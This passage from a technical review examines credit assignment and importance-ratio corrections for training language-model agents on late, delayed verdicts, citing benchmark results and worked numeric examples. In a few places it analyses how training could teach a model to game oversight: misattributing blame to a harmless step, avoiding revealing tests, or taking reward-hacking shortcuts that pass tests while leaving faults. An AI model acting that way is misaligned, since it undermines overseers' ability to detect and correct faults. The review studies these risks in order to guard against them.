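HCAPO's denominator is questionable. The original formula divides an action's probability given the outcome by its probability without that knowledge, whereas HCAPO divides by the average across actions in the attempt. Suppose that average is 0.5. A routine step with a probability of 0.95 with or without hindsight has a true ratio of 1, but HCAPO gives it 1.9 before limiting. If hindsight raises a crucial step's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the true ratio is 4, but HCAPO gives it 0.8. The method may therefore reward predictable steps as well as important ones.

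HCAPO finds the steps that mattered in successes, but the most valuable late verdicts are often about failures. If a failed attempt has a reward of 0, multiplying that reward by any ratio still gives 0, so a verdict that the work was faulty would not single out decision 12.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the extra pass by counting outcomes. They assume that each action leads to exactly one next state and that the chance of success depends only on the state. The ratio for a successful outcome then becomes

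ρ = Φ(next state) / Φ(current state)

where Φ is the chance of success from a state. To estimate it, they pool eight attempts at the same task and merge identical states. Suppose all eight reach the same room. Four go left, of which three succeed, and four go right, of which one succeeds. The chance of success is 0.5 in the room, 0.75 after going left and 0.25 after going right, so the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. GraphHCA takes the logarithm of the ratio, compares it with those of other actions from the same state, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. It also applies a mild discount so that detours lower a state's value.

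Zhu and colleagues compared methods on ALFWorld and on WebShop, in which an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. The success rates for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were as follows:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a value model | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
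| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% | 81.3% | 82.4% |

PPO came last in three of the four settings, which fits the concern that a value model needs many outcomes before it is useful. GraphHCA came first in all four. The evidence for HCAPO is mixed. Tan and colleagues report that it raised the larger model's success on WebShop from 66.1% with GRPO to 73.8%, but GRPO scored 75.4% in the later comparison, so a weak baseline may explain that gain. The gains on ALFWorld are larger and appear in both papers. HCAPO reached 96.9% there with an optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring actions.

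These tasks last tens of turns, not weeks. ALFWorld allows 50 steps. WebShop usually allows 15, and the trained agents needed only about six to eight. Every attempt gets an outcome as soon as it ends.

GraphHCA would probably do little for the software task. After a dozen decisions of 200 tokens each, two attempts would almost never be in exactly the same state. When only one recorded action leaves a state, GraphHCA gives no step-level credit, so it would fall back to GRPO. Engineers could merge similar states, such as those with the same failing tests, but the merged states might still differ in ways that affect the chance of success.

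### Restarting from a saved state

When a situation does not recur naturally, engineers can recreate it. They save the state before decision 12, restore it later, let the model choose differently and compare the results. Zhang proves that the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if both branches start from the same state and continue under the same policy, environment and grading.

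Logs alone do not provide this guarantee, and Zhang shows that they may not even reveal whether an effect is positive or negative. Suppose a server is equally likely to run an old or a new version of some software, and the log omits the output that shows which. The model always applies patch A to the new version and patch B to the old one, and every attempt succeeds. If A works on both versions and B works only on the old one, A is better by 0.5 on average. If B works on both and A works only on the new one, A is worse by 0.5. The logs are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which patch is better.

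The saved state also has to include the files, databases and running programs that the original actions affected, because feeding an old transcript back into a model does not restore them. Zhang recommends running nominally identical branches several times to measure how much they differ by chance.

A restart removes the noise from earlier decisions, because both branches share them, but leaves the noise from later ones. In the example with 100 equal decisions, 88 decisions still follow decision 12, so the required number of verdicts falls only from about 780 to about 700. For decision 95, it falls to about 45. Restarts are therefore most efficient near the end of a task, unless the branches can also share later random events, as they can in a simulator.

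Every continuation also needs its own verdict. If each verdict takes another 21 days, restarts make the shortage worse. When a reviewer has found a fault, they can sometimes write a test that detects it. Engineers could then restart from decision 12 many times and learn within minutes whether each continuation contains the same fault. The current policy would produce the continuations, so the data would not be stale.

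### SMB Bench: 90 days and one grade

Bansal and colleagues used restarts to train an agent in SMB Bench, a simulated wholesale business they released in November 2026. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and six regular business customers. The agent, a language model, starts each morning in a fresh conversation, with company records and its own notes. It orders stock and decides whether to cover shortfalls with emergency purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Its only grade is the change in the business's value over 90 days.

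Several consequences of the agent's decisions appear late or stay hidden. The records omit sales lost to empty shelves, so demand looks lower than it was. When business customers receive less than they ordered, they order less in later weeks, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls cut their order volume by two-thirds. Emergency purchases prevent this but use up cash the agent needs for future stock.

Each of six businesses runs under three conditions, making 18 tasks. Customers react to shortfalls in two of the conditions but not in the other. In one of those two, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The agent sees the same information on the first morning in all three conditions.

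Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on every task and obtained 859 valid runs. They compared the models with a fixed rule that places orders based on recent sales and the cheapest quote. The rule earned an average of $6,412, and only three models did better. GPT-6 Astra averaged $7,749, slightly more than the $7,703 that Gemini 4 Carbon made, and Claude Fable 5.2 came third with $7,275. The weakest model lost $8,667. A scripted expert earned $10,795.

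For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 21.4% of these, the agent wrote that its own shortfalls had caused orders to fall. In only 3.7% of the 323, the agent wrote this and also protected all six customers within three mornings. Some agents protected customers before they had seen any harm, so the 3.7% doesn't measure how often agents protected customers. Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, had fully protected them by day 14. But Grok 4.7 identified the link in 26 quarters and never acted on it within three days.

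The agents also often failed to act on their own forecasts. In 107 of 136 cases in which an agent wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. When Bansal and colleagues replayed 50 episodes with the extra orders that two of the models had called for in their notes, the quarter's value rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. Finding the cause was only part of the difficulty for these agents. Better credit assignment in training has to change what the model does, not just produce a correct explanation in its notes.

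#### Training from restored days

Bansal and colleagues first tried training on a short-term proxy, a score for each morning's order of onions. The daily score rose, but profit over 90 days fell. Products share delivery fees, stock ages from one morning to the next, and every purchase draws on the same cash, so an onion order that scores well can still hurt the business. A provisional test pass could mislead training on the software task in the same way, by rewarding a local result that makes the whole worse.

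They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on whole continuations. They took recorded runs by stronger models on four of the businesses, picked a morning between days 60 and 85, and restored the simulator to that point. Qwen continued to day 89 four times from the same state, with the same random events each time. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise. With R̄ as the average reward of the four, the advantage was approximately

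A = (R − R̄) / R̄

If one continuation out of four won, it got +3 and the others got −1 each. If all four won or all four lost, each got 0.

The simple win-or-lose reward mattered. When Bansal and colleagues instead used profit in dollars and counted a crashed run as a $65,000 loss, one crash made the other three continuations look excellent, even if they had done worse than the recorded run. The share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the win-or-lose reward. The two training recipes also normalised the advantage differently, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

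The main run had only four updates, with 16 continuations in each. Half of the 16 starting states produced a mixture of wins and losses and so gave any signal. Bansal and colleagues then tested the model on a business it had not seen, using the same instructions for the trained and untrained versions and 12 quarters for each:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times per quarter the agent withdrew customer protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
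| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognition that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training made the agent more consistent without making it noticeably better at recognising hidden demand. The effect on profit is uncertain, with an estimated gain of $1,489, a standard error of $1,133 and a 95% interval from about −$730 to $3,710. If the true gain is $1,489, detecting it with 80% power would take about 55 quarters for each version. On another business, used to develop the instructions, the trained model's higher average depended on counting one crashed run of the untrained model as a $25,000 loss.

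The trained agent still lost money, while GPT-6 Astra made $1,969 on the same business. The agent spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with Astra's $4,190, because it kept less than a day's stock when deliveries took 1.3 days on average. An instruction to keep stock low was probably part of the cause. The restarts may have contributed, because they began on day 60 at the earliest, so the agent got no practice in them at building up stock at the start of a quarter. Bansal and colleagues suggest restarting from days 12 to 59 next. That would cover more of the decisions with long-delayed effects, but more later decisions would also affect each result.

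### When the reviewer names the step

If the reviewer reports that decision 12 caused the fault, the trainer can concentrate the verdict on 200 tokens instead of spreading it over 20,000. One simple rule is

Aₜ = A · (1 − w) for every other decision, and Aₜ = A for the named one

where w is the trainer's confidence in the reviewer's explanation. At w = 0 every decision gets the same blame, as in GRPO, and at w = 1 only the named decision gets any. At w = 0.8 the other 99 decisions each get a fifth of the full blame, which reduces the variance they add by a factor of 25.

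Having reviewers name the decision that caused a fault could save hundreds of verdicts, but only if they are usually right. Suppose they name the true cause 70% of the time. If their mistakes fall at random on the other 99 decisions, each of these gets about 0.3% of the blame, which is harmless. Systematic mistakes are much worse. Reviewers may tend to name the step that revealed a fault instead of the one that caused it. If the remaining 30% of the blame always falls on the decision to run a revealing test, training will discourage such tests, making the policy harder to oversee, and more verdicts will strengthen the effect.

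Comparing several attempts can catch some of these errors. In *Self-Credit* (2026), Yin, Yin and colleagues have the model name its important steps and then check its choices against other attempts at the same task. A named step in a successful attempt normally gets extra credit, but loses it if failed attempts name a matching step. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones name a step, that step can receive a larger penalty. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, the method beat its strongest competitor by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one.

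Steps the model does not name keep their ordinary credit or blame. This is a sensible precaution for oversight, because otherwise a model could learn to name a harmless step to reduce the penalty on the step that caused the fault. Matching is easy for searches that return the same documents, but much harder for edits to different codebases.

Some errors would go undetected in any comparison of this kind. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-level signals used in training and evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If the same reviewers identify faulty steps for training and later judge the trained model, a model that has learned their mistakes could appear to have improved.

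Restarts are a more independent check. For a random sample of verdicts, engineers can restore the state just before the named step, have the model choose a different action several times, and test each result for the reported fault. If the fault appears as often as it does when the model repeats the original action, the reviewer probably named the wrong step.

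## Reweighting old actions for the current policy

Suppose the reviewer has named decision 12 and the trainer has turned the verdict into an advantage for it. The policy that made the decision is now 2,100 updates old, but the policy gradient requires an average over the current policy's actions. Importance ratios correct for this mismatch by giving an old action more weight if the current policy would take it more often than the old one did, and less if it would take it less often. The correction is exact in principle, but its noise grows so fast with the length of the text it covers that nobody could apply it to the whole software task. Practical methods therefore correct only part of the difference between the two policies.

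### One average, two policies

Write μ for the behaviour policy and π for the current policy. Multiplying and dividing by μ(a) turns an average over one into an average over the other:

E_π[f(a)] = Σₐ π(a) f(a) = Σₐ μ(a) · (π(a) / μ(a)) · f(a) = E_μ[ρ(a) f(a)]

Here f(a) is anything that depends on the action, such as its reward or its term in the policy gradient, and ρ(a) = π(a)/μ(a) is the importance ratio.

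Suppose a model can do a task by a shortcut, which gives sound work 40% of the time, or by a careful method, which does so 90% of the time. The old policy took the shortcut in 80% of tasks, and the current one takes it in 20%. The ratio of current to old probability is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the shortcut and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the careful method. Out of 100 old tasks, 80 used the shortcut and 32 of these were sound, while 20 used the careful method and 18 were sound, so the old success rate is 50%. The weighted count of successes is 32 × 0.25 + 18 × 4 = 80, which gives a success rate of 80% for the current policy. This matches the direct calculation, 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.8.

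Reweighting works only if the old policy tried everything the current policy does. If the old policy had always taken the shortcut, the log would hold 40 successes with a weight of 0.2 each, and the estimate would be 8%. No weight can make up for the missing verdicts on the careful method. Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, unless a setting such as top-p sampling excludes it, but an action with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly be missing from a log of 1,000 tasks. If the policy began rechecking its early work only last week, it can't learn about rechecking from verdicts on older tasks.

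### What the weights cost

In the example, the 20 careful tasks supply 72 of the 80 weighted successes, so the estimate depends mostly on a fifth of the data. The effective sample size measures this loss:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the 100 tasks, the effective sample size is 100² / (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²), or about 31, so the weighted estimate is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 31 tasks. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training. If the weights and the gradients are only weakly correlated, the variance of a weighted gradient is about the variance for a single trajectory divided by the effective sample size.

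They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using answers generated 10 updates earlier. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed, so a few trajectories dominated each update. The KL divergence between the old and new policies then spiked, and reward and accuracy fell sharply. Their remedy, VCPO, multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective sample size to its normal on-policy level, so a fall to a quarter of that level halves the step. It also uses a baseline designed to minimise the variance of the weighted gradients. With VCPO, training remained stable on data up to 128 updates old.

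The effective sample size can be high even when the weights have failed to correct the estimate. If the old policy used the careful method once in 1,000 tasks, a batch of 100 probably contains no example of it. In that case all 100 weights are about 0.2, the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, and the estimate is still 8%. The problem shows up in the average weight, which is about 0.2 when it should be close to 1.

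### Why whole trajectories are out of reach

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the tool results. If the tools have not changed, their part is the same for both policies and cancels:

ρ(trajectory) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

A product of 20,000 numbers can be huge or tiny even if each is close to 1. If every token in the software task had a ratio of 1.001, the product would be about 480 million. At 0.999, it would be about two billionths.

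Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples such weights require. The number is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the current policy from the old one:

n ≈ exp(KL(π ‖ μ)), where KL(π ‖ μ) = E_π[log ρ]

They prove that a sample size of about the exponential of the KL divergence is both sufficient and necessary, with a margin set by how much log ρ typically varies. With far fewer samples, even the average weight will probably come out below its true value of 1. In the two-method example, the KL divergence is 0.83 nats, and its exponential is 2.3.

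The KL divergence of a trajectory is the sum of the divergences at its steps. If 2,100 updates have produced a divergence of 0.001 nats per token and the change is spread evenly, the probability of a typical token has shifted by about 4%.

| Text the ratio covers | Tokens | KL divergence | Samples needed | What still comes from the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 12 | 200 | 0.2 nats | About 1 | The route to the situation and everything after the decision |
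| Decisions 1 to 12 | 2,400 | 2.4 nats | About 11 | Everything after the decision |
| The whole trajectory | 20,000 | 20 nats | About 5 × 10⁸ | Nothing |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire run used about 5.3 million trajectories. The ten reviewers in the earlier example would need almost 100,000 years to judge 500 million. The 500 million figure is rough, since independent shifts would make log ρ vary by about 6 nats, a factor of about 500 in either direction, but even the low end is about 900,000 verdicts. Under the same assumption, a typical old trajectory has a weight of e⁻²⁰, so most batches would barely change the policy until one contained a trajectory with an enormous weight.

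These weights have a variance of about e⁴⁰, so estimating the sample size from variance gives an even larger figure, more than 10¹⁷. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that variance often greatly overstates the number of samples needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that variance depends on the squared weights, so a few huge ones dominate it, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights.

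For decision 12, "about one" means that the weights add very little noise, but a single verdict would still be far too few because the verdicts themselves are noisy and rare faults raise the requirement. For a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis use the divergence over only the cases in which the event occurs, instead of the divergence of the whole policy. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) builds on this version of the result. If a fault appears in 1% of tasks and is unrelated to the policy's drift, the requirement is 100 times as large, or about 120 samples for decision 12.

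These estimates depend heavily on the assumed drift. At 0.01 nats per token, reweighting decision 12 alone would require about 7 samples, the first 12 decisions together more than 10¹⁰, and the whole trajectory more than 10⁸⁶.

### Correcting one decision at a time

The cheapest correction gives each decision its own ratio:

g = E_μ[ Σₜ ρₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], with ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

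This has low variance but is biased in two ways, because the old policy chose the actions both before and after decision 12. For example, if the current policy has learned to recheck its work and would now repair the fault, the ratio doesn't reflect that.

GRPO and many related methods compute a separate ratio for each token, which introduces a bias because the ratio ignores how likely each policy was to write the tokens before it. Suppose the old policy began half its answers with a certain token, and the current policy begins only one in 1,000 with it. After that token, both policies write the same second token half the time. The second token's ratio is 1, so it receives a full-strength update. Its correct weight is 1/500, because the current policy is 500 times less likely to write the first token. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) uses a similar two-token case to prove that this mismatch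 can grow without limit while the token's own ratio looks normal.

An update in a situation the current policy never reaches can still change a language model's behaviour elsewhere, because the model uses the same parameters in every situation. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers that were two training steps old. With GRPO, the reward was much lower than without the delay and fluctuated widely.

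The correct weight at step t is the prefix ratio, the product of the ratios up to and including that step:

ρ₁:ₜ = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₜ

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that weighting step t's term by the prefix ratio, the product of the ratios up to and including step t, gives an unbiased gradient with less variance than using the ratio for the whole trajectory. The ratios after step t average 1, so they add only noise to that step's term. When the policies differ only slightly, the variance of the full ratio is about H/t times that of the prefix ratio, where H is the total number of steps. At step 12 of 100, that is a factor of about eight, and it grows exponentially as the policies move apart.

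The proof assumes that Aₜ is the advantage under the current policy. A late verdict does not provide this, because it also reflects what the old policy did after decision 12. For a raw verdict, the prefix ratio therefore removes only the bias from the route to the decision. Removing the bias from later actions as well would require the ratio for the whole trajectory.

In practice, even the prefix ratio has to be limited. Zhang and colleagues limit it to a range that widens with the square root of the token's position, because the spread of its logarithm grows at that rate. A fixed range would affect late tokens far more often than early ones. Their method had the best average accuracy in mathematics tests with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, on tasks of up to five turns and 8,000 tokens. Lei and colleagues avoid the long product by multiplying a token's ratio by the smallest earlier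 ratio. This reduced instability in their experiments, but it is a weak substitute for the full product on long texts. With the drift assumed above, the smallest of the 2,200 ratios before decision 12 would be about 0.86, while their product would typically be about 0.11.

In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid using ratios for most tokens. They accept each old token with probability ρₜ/M, where M is the largest ratio any token could have in that position. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected ones keep their ratio. Li and colleagues correctly note that the accepted tokens alone follow the current policy's distribution, but the accepted and rejected tokens together do not. In the two-method example, M is 4, so every careful task is accepted and counts once instead of four times. The estimated success rate is 27.5%, or 63% after dividing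 by the average weight, when it should be 80%. The method improved results on mathematics and search tasks, probably because it shrinks large ratios, not because it removes the bias.

### Retrace and V-trace

Two older methods correct for what happened after the decision. They rely on a critic, which can estimate value at any point where the old trajectory no longer reflects what the current policy would do.

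Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, introduced Retrace. It updates the estimated value of an action using the critic's later errors δₜ:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + Σₜ γᵗ (c₁ c₂ … cₜ) δₜ, with cᵢ = λ min(1, ρᵢ)

Each factor cᵢ determines how much of a later error passes back to earlier actions. No factor can exceed 1, so the product of the factors cannot explode. Munos and colleagues prove that, with exact averages and a discount factor below 1, the estimates converge to the current policy's true values however different the two policies are. The variance is low, and capping the ratio causes no lasting bias if the critic can represent the true values.

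With these clipped weights, very little of a late verdict reaches the original decision directly. If a 200-token decision counts as one action and the drift is 0.001 nats per token, min(1, ρ) averages about 0.75. The product of these weights over the 88 decisions after decision 12 averages about 10⁻¹¹. Almost all the credit would have to come from the critic, which would need to have learned from other verdicts how to recognise the fault.

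V-trace comes from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, a system in which many copies of a policy play games while a central learner moves a few updates ahead of them. It puts separate caps on two uses of the ratio. The cap c̄, on the factors that carry errors backward, affects only how fast the critic learns. The cap ρ̄, on the weight of each error, also affects what the critic learns. With ρ̄ in place, the critic learns the value of a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one:

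π_ρ̄(a | s) ∝ min(ρ̄ μ(a | s), π(a | s))

In the two-method example, a cap of ρ̄ = 1 gives each method equal probability, so the critic learns a success rate of 65% instead of 80%. With ρ̄ = 4, it would learn the correct 80%, but with more noise. The policy update multiplies the resulting advantage by the capped ratio for that action. Like the per-decision correction, the update still averages over situations that the old policy reached.

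A recent descendant of V-trace is *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an actor-critic method for language models. Hu and colleagues use the term "advantage staleness" for the problem that an advantage can still reflect the old policy's later actions even after its weight has been corrected. They estimate it as

Âₜ = δₜ + Σⱼ (γλ)^(j−t) ρ̄ⱼ δⱼ, summed over later steps j

where ρ̄ⱼ is the ratio for step j, limited from above and below. Each error is multiplied by only its own ratio, so unlike in Retrace, the final error can reach decision 12 at close to full strength if γλ is close to 1. With unlimited ratios, the correct critic for this formula is the one that predicts the current policy's results. With all ratios set to 1, it is the one that predicts the old policy's.

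COPC also ignores tokens whose own ratios lie outside a set range. Hu and colleagues find that a stricter limit on one correction tends to work better with a looser limit on the other. COPC beat the best competing asynchronous method by 2.03 percentage points in mathematics with tools and 2.77 in search, and it still led when the data were 64 updates old. This is encouraging evidence for correcting advantages as well as weights, although 64 updates is only 3% of the delay in the software task.

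### Clipping in PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO limit how much the policy can gain from changing an action's probability. Both maximise the average of

min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. When the clipped term is the smaller one, the objective is flat and the action has no gradient. With ε = 0.2 and decision 12 as a single action, a late verdict has the following weight:

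| Verdict | Action is now four times as common | Action is now a quarter as common |
|---|---|---|
| Good (A = +1) | 0 | +0.25 |
| Bad (A = −1) | −4 | 0 |

The zeros are cases where the policy has already moved in the right direction. The −4 is useful for late oversight because the verdict counts four times against a choice that training has made four times as common, whereas the delay-adapted rule described earlier would count it only once. The larger weight also adds noise. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO keeps the gradient of a bad token however large its ratio, so clipping does not limit the noise from bad verdicts.

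Clipping can discard too much when the verdict is good. It makes sense when μ is only a few updates old, but after 2,100 updates, many actions will be outside the range before the new update begins. With the assumed drift, about three quarters of 200-token decisions would have ratios below 0.8 or above 1.2. If the drift were spread evenly, most individual tokens would stay inside the range, but tokens where the policy's choice had changed would not.

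Large asynchronous systems use the clipped objective with strict limits on how old a trajectory can be. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which its developers used to train a model of about 500 billion parameters, generates each trajectory entirely under one policy version and uses that version in the ratio. It also limits how many versions can separate generation from training. The set of active versions moves forward only when every trajectory from the oldest version has gone into training. This works for long answers that finish hours late, but a trajectory that waited three weeks for its verdict would halt the system, so late verdicts would need a separate queue.

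### Ratios for a whole sequence

Another family of methods gives every token in a sequence the same weight, based on the product of the per-token probability ratios between the current and old policies. The full product is unbiased but has very high variance, so each method modifies it.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

ρ_GSPO = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T)

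For a typical old software trajectory with a full ratio of e⁻²⁰, GSPO's ratio is e^(−20/20,000), or 0.999. This removes almost all of the variance, but also almost all of the correction. The ratio is more useful for measuring how far the policy has moved, which is how GSPO's clipping uses it, than for estimating how likely the trajectory is under the current policy.

Truncation replaces any weight above a limit c with c. Huang and colleagues tested several ways to limit weights and found that a limit of 8 on the whole-sequence ratio delayed collapse the longest. Training at a staleness of 10 updates still collapsed without their other changes. Like the capped ratios described earlier, truncation gives too little weight to faults that training has reinforced.

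He and colleagues limit the average ratio of a group instead of each ratio. Suppose four answers to a prompt have ratios of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 7, with an average of 2. If the limit is 1.2, their method multiplies all four by 0.6, so the last becomes 4.2. Truncating each ratio at 1.2 would change only the last, to 1.2. Scaling the group keeps the answers' relative weights and thus the direction of the group's gradient. They prove that, for two fixed policies, the bias from this scaling vanishes as the group grows, whereas the bias from limiting each trajectory may remain. But when a real-world outcome covers only one answer, there is no group to average over.

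A smoother option is to raise every ratio to a power α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 keeps the full correction, while α = 0 gives every trajectory the same weight. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) chooses the largest α that keeps a group's effective sample size above a target. In the two-method example, α = 0.5 turns weights of 0.25 and 4 into 0.5 and 2. The effective sample size rises from 31 to 64, but the estimate, after dividing by the average weight, falls from 80% to 65% because it now describes a policy that uses each method half the time.

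Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested this method on mathematics with data 32 updates old. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 44.4%, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 42.3% for M2PO, which discards the tokens that have drifted most. In the software task, keeping the effective sample size at half the number of trajectories would require an α of about 0.13, so the weighted data would describe a policy much closer to the one from three weeks ago than to the current one.

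### Separating the correction from the step limit

PPO's objective uses the old policy both as the policy that produced the data and as the reference point for limiting the next step. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, use a separate policy for each role. The behaviour policy μ must be the one that acted, but the reference, which they call the proximal policy, can be any recent version. When they trained PPO on data from several iterations earlier, performance quickly fell unless they separated the two.

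Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, write out the version of this decoupled objective that the asynchronous system AReaL introduced for language models:

(π_prox / μ) · min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), with r = π / π_prox

When the verdict on decision 12 arrives, the trainer can use the current policy as π_prox. If the faulty choice has become four times as common, the first factor is fixed at 4. The second ratio, r, starts at 1, so the clipping range limits only the change made by this update. At the start of the update, the four weights in the table above become +4, +0.25, −4 and −0.25, which is the exact correction for that decision taken alone.

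This suits late verdicts well because the trainer can read μ from the log and compute π_prox from the current weights, without a copy of the old model. But the objective still has the weaknesses of per-decision ratios. It leaves out how the current policy would reach the situation and what that policy would do next, and it doesn't limit π_prox/μ. Capping that ratio reduces the noise but brings back the bias against actions that have become more common.

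Ritter and colleagues object that extra ratios add variance and that clipping is a poor way to limit policy changes. Since r starts at 1, clipping has no effect on the first step, and it cannot reverse that step if it is too large. Their method, OAPL, penalises distance from the policy that produced the data instead of using importance weights.

### When a new model has replaced the old one

All these methods assume that π is a later version of μ. In three weeks, a developer may have switched to a different base model. If the new model uses the same tokens, the trainer can still compute a ratio, but the policies may differ much more. At 0.1 nats per token, the divergence for decision 12 alone would be 20 nats, as much as for the whole trajectory in the earlier example.

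If the new model splits text into different tokens, it assigns no probability to the old token sequence, so the ratios for individual tokens are undefined. Re-encoding the text gives the probability of one new sequence, but each model can usually produce the same text through many sequences, so the ratio between the new and old sequence probabilities is not the exact ratio for the text. The same problem arises if the new model uses different tools or a different format for calling them, since the old action may no longer be available.

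Setting the ratio to 1 in these cases would not solve the problem, because it assumes that both models act alike and would train the new model on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were its own. The verdict still contains information about the work, but the trainer has to use it in a way that does not depend on the old policy's probabilities.

### The case against reweighting

Osband (2026) argues in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* that importance ratios are the wrong tool even when they are exact. They recover the current policy's gradient on average over unlimited data, but that gradient may not be the most useful update from a limited batch. Old data contain many actions that the current policy has already learned to avoid, and penalising them again adds noise. A rare success may provide new information, but importance weighting reduces its influence when the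 current policy rarely takes the action.

Osband's alternative, first proposed in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026), uses only the current policy's probabilities. An action's surprisal is −log π(a | s), which is large when the current policy would rarely take it. Multiplying it by the advantage gives a quantity called delight, which determines the action's weight:

w = σ( −A log π(a | s) / η ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

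η is a constant, normally 1. If the current policy gives an action a probability of 0.01, its weight is 0.99 after a success with A = 1 and 0.01 after a failure with A = −1. For actions the policy takes almost every time, the weight is about 0.5 either way.

The main evidence comes from a task in which a small network guesses handwritten digits and learns only whether each guess was right. The guesses came from a version of the network 1,000 updates old. After 10,000 updates, the error rate was 90% without correction, about 8% with exact importance ratios, and 2% with Osband's method. The delay was 10% of the run, a much larger share than in most tests of stale data. The ratios were also tested under ideal conditions, because the old probabilities were known exactly.

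In another test, a small transformer learned to reverse a sequence of tokens. Osband's method with a maximum delay of 100 updates beat tuned versions of PPO and importance-weighted policy gradient whose maximum delay was 1. When the test combined delay with faulty data, corrupted rewards and rare examples of success, the transformer learned to reverse sequences of about 13 tokens with Osband's method, compared with about 5 with PPO and 3.5 with importance weighting.

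These results show that an exact ratio need not give the best update. Osband describes them as controlled diagnostics in small models, and they include no test on a full-scale language-model system. It is also unclear whether the method would suit late oversight, where the most valuable verdicts are often about failures.

With A = −1, the verdict keeps a weight of 0.29 if the current policy would repeat the faulty choice 40% of the time. The weight falls further as the policy abandons the mistake, which is reasonable. But if the fault is serious and the policy still makes the choice once in 1,000 tasks, the weight is only about 0.001. Raising the penalty to A = −3 lowers the weight to about one billionth, so tripling the penalty makes the update more than 300,000 times smaller. Anyone training a model to avoid rare disasters would need to limit this effect by clipping advantages and capping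 surprisal, as Osband recommends for practical use.

The method can also reinforce undeserved rewards. Osband uses the term "false delight" for cases where a surprising action gets a high reward through luck, a checker error or reward hacking. A new shortcut that passes the tests but leaves a fault would get a weight close to 1 on the day of the task, and the late verdict against it would get a lower weight. Osband suggests adding ratio corrections when reliable behaviour probabilities are available, as they would be for decision 12 if the engineers had logged them.

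## Training on data hundreds of updates old

Every practical correction in the last section leaves some bias, and it is hard to tell from theory how much that bias harms a language model. Several teams have tested this by training models on answers that were hundreds or thousands of updates old. Ordinary GRPO learned less from such data, and in some set-ups it collapsed. Three modified methods, using answers up to about 256, 400 and 1,000 updates old respectively, did about as well as training on fresh data.

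### M2PO: nothing newer than 256 updates

In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) kept the age of the training data nearly constant. The policy from 256 updates earlier wrote each batch of answers, and each batch was used for four updates, so the data was 256 to 259 updates old. Until a version that old existed, the original model wrote the answers. Training ran for 4,000 updates on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers.

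Under ordinary GRPO, older data led to slower learning and lower accuracy. To find out whether the data or the algorithm caused this, Zheng and colleagues removed clipping. The model then learned much faster at first, sometimes as fast as with fresh data, but later collapsed. The old answers evidently still held most of the useful information, and clipping was discarding it. Tokens with ratios far from 1 tended to be the ones where the model had spread its probability over several continuations. The tokens GRPO clipped most often included "First", "Thus" and "simplify", which open or connect the steps of a solution.

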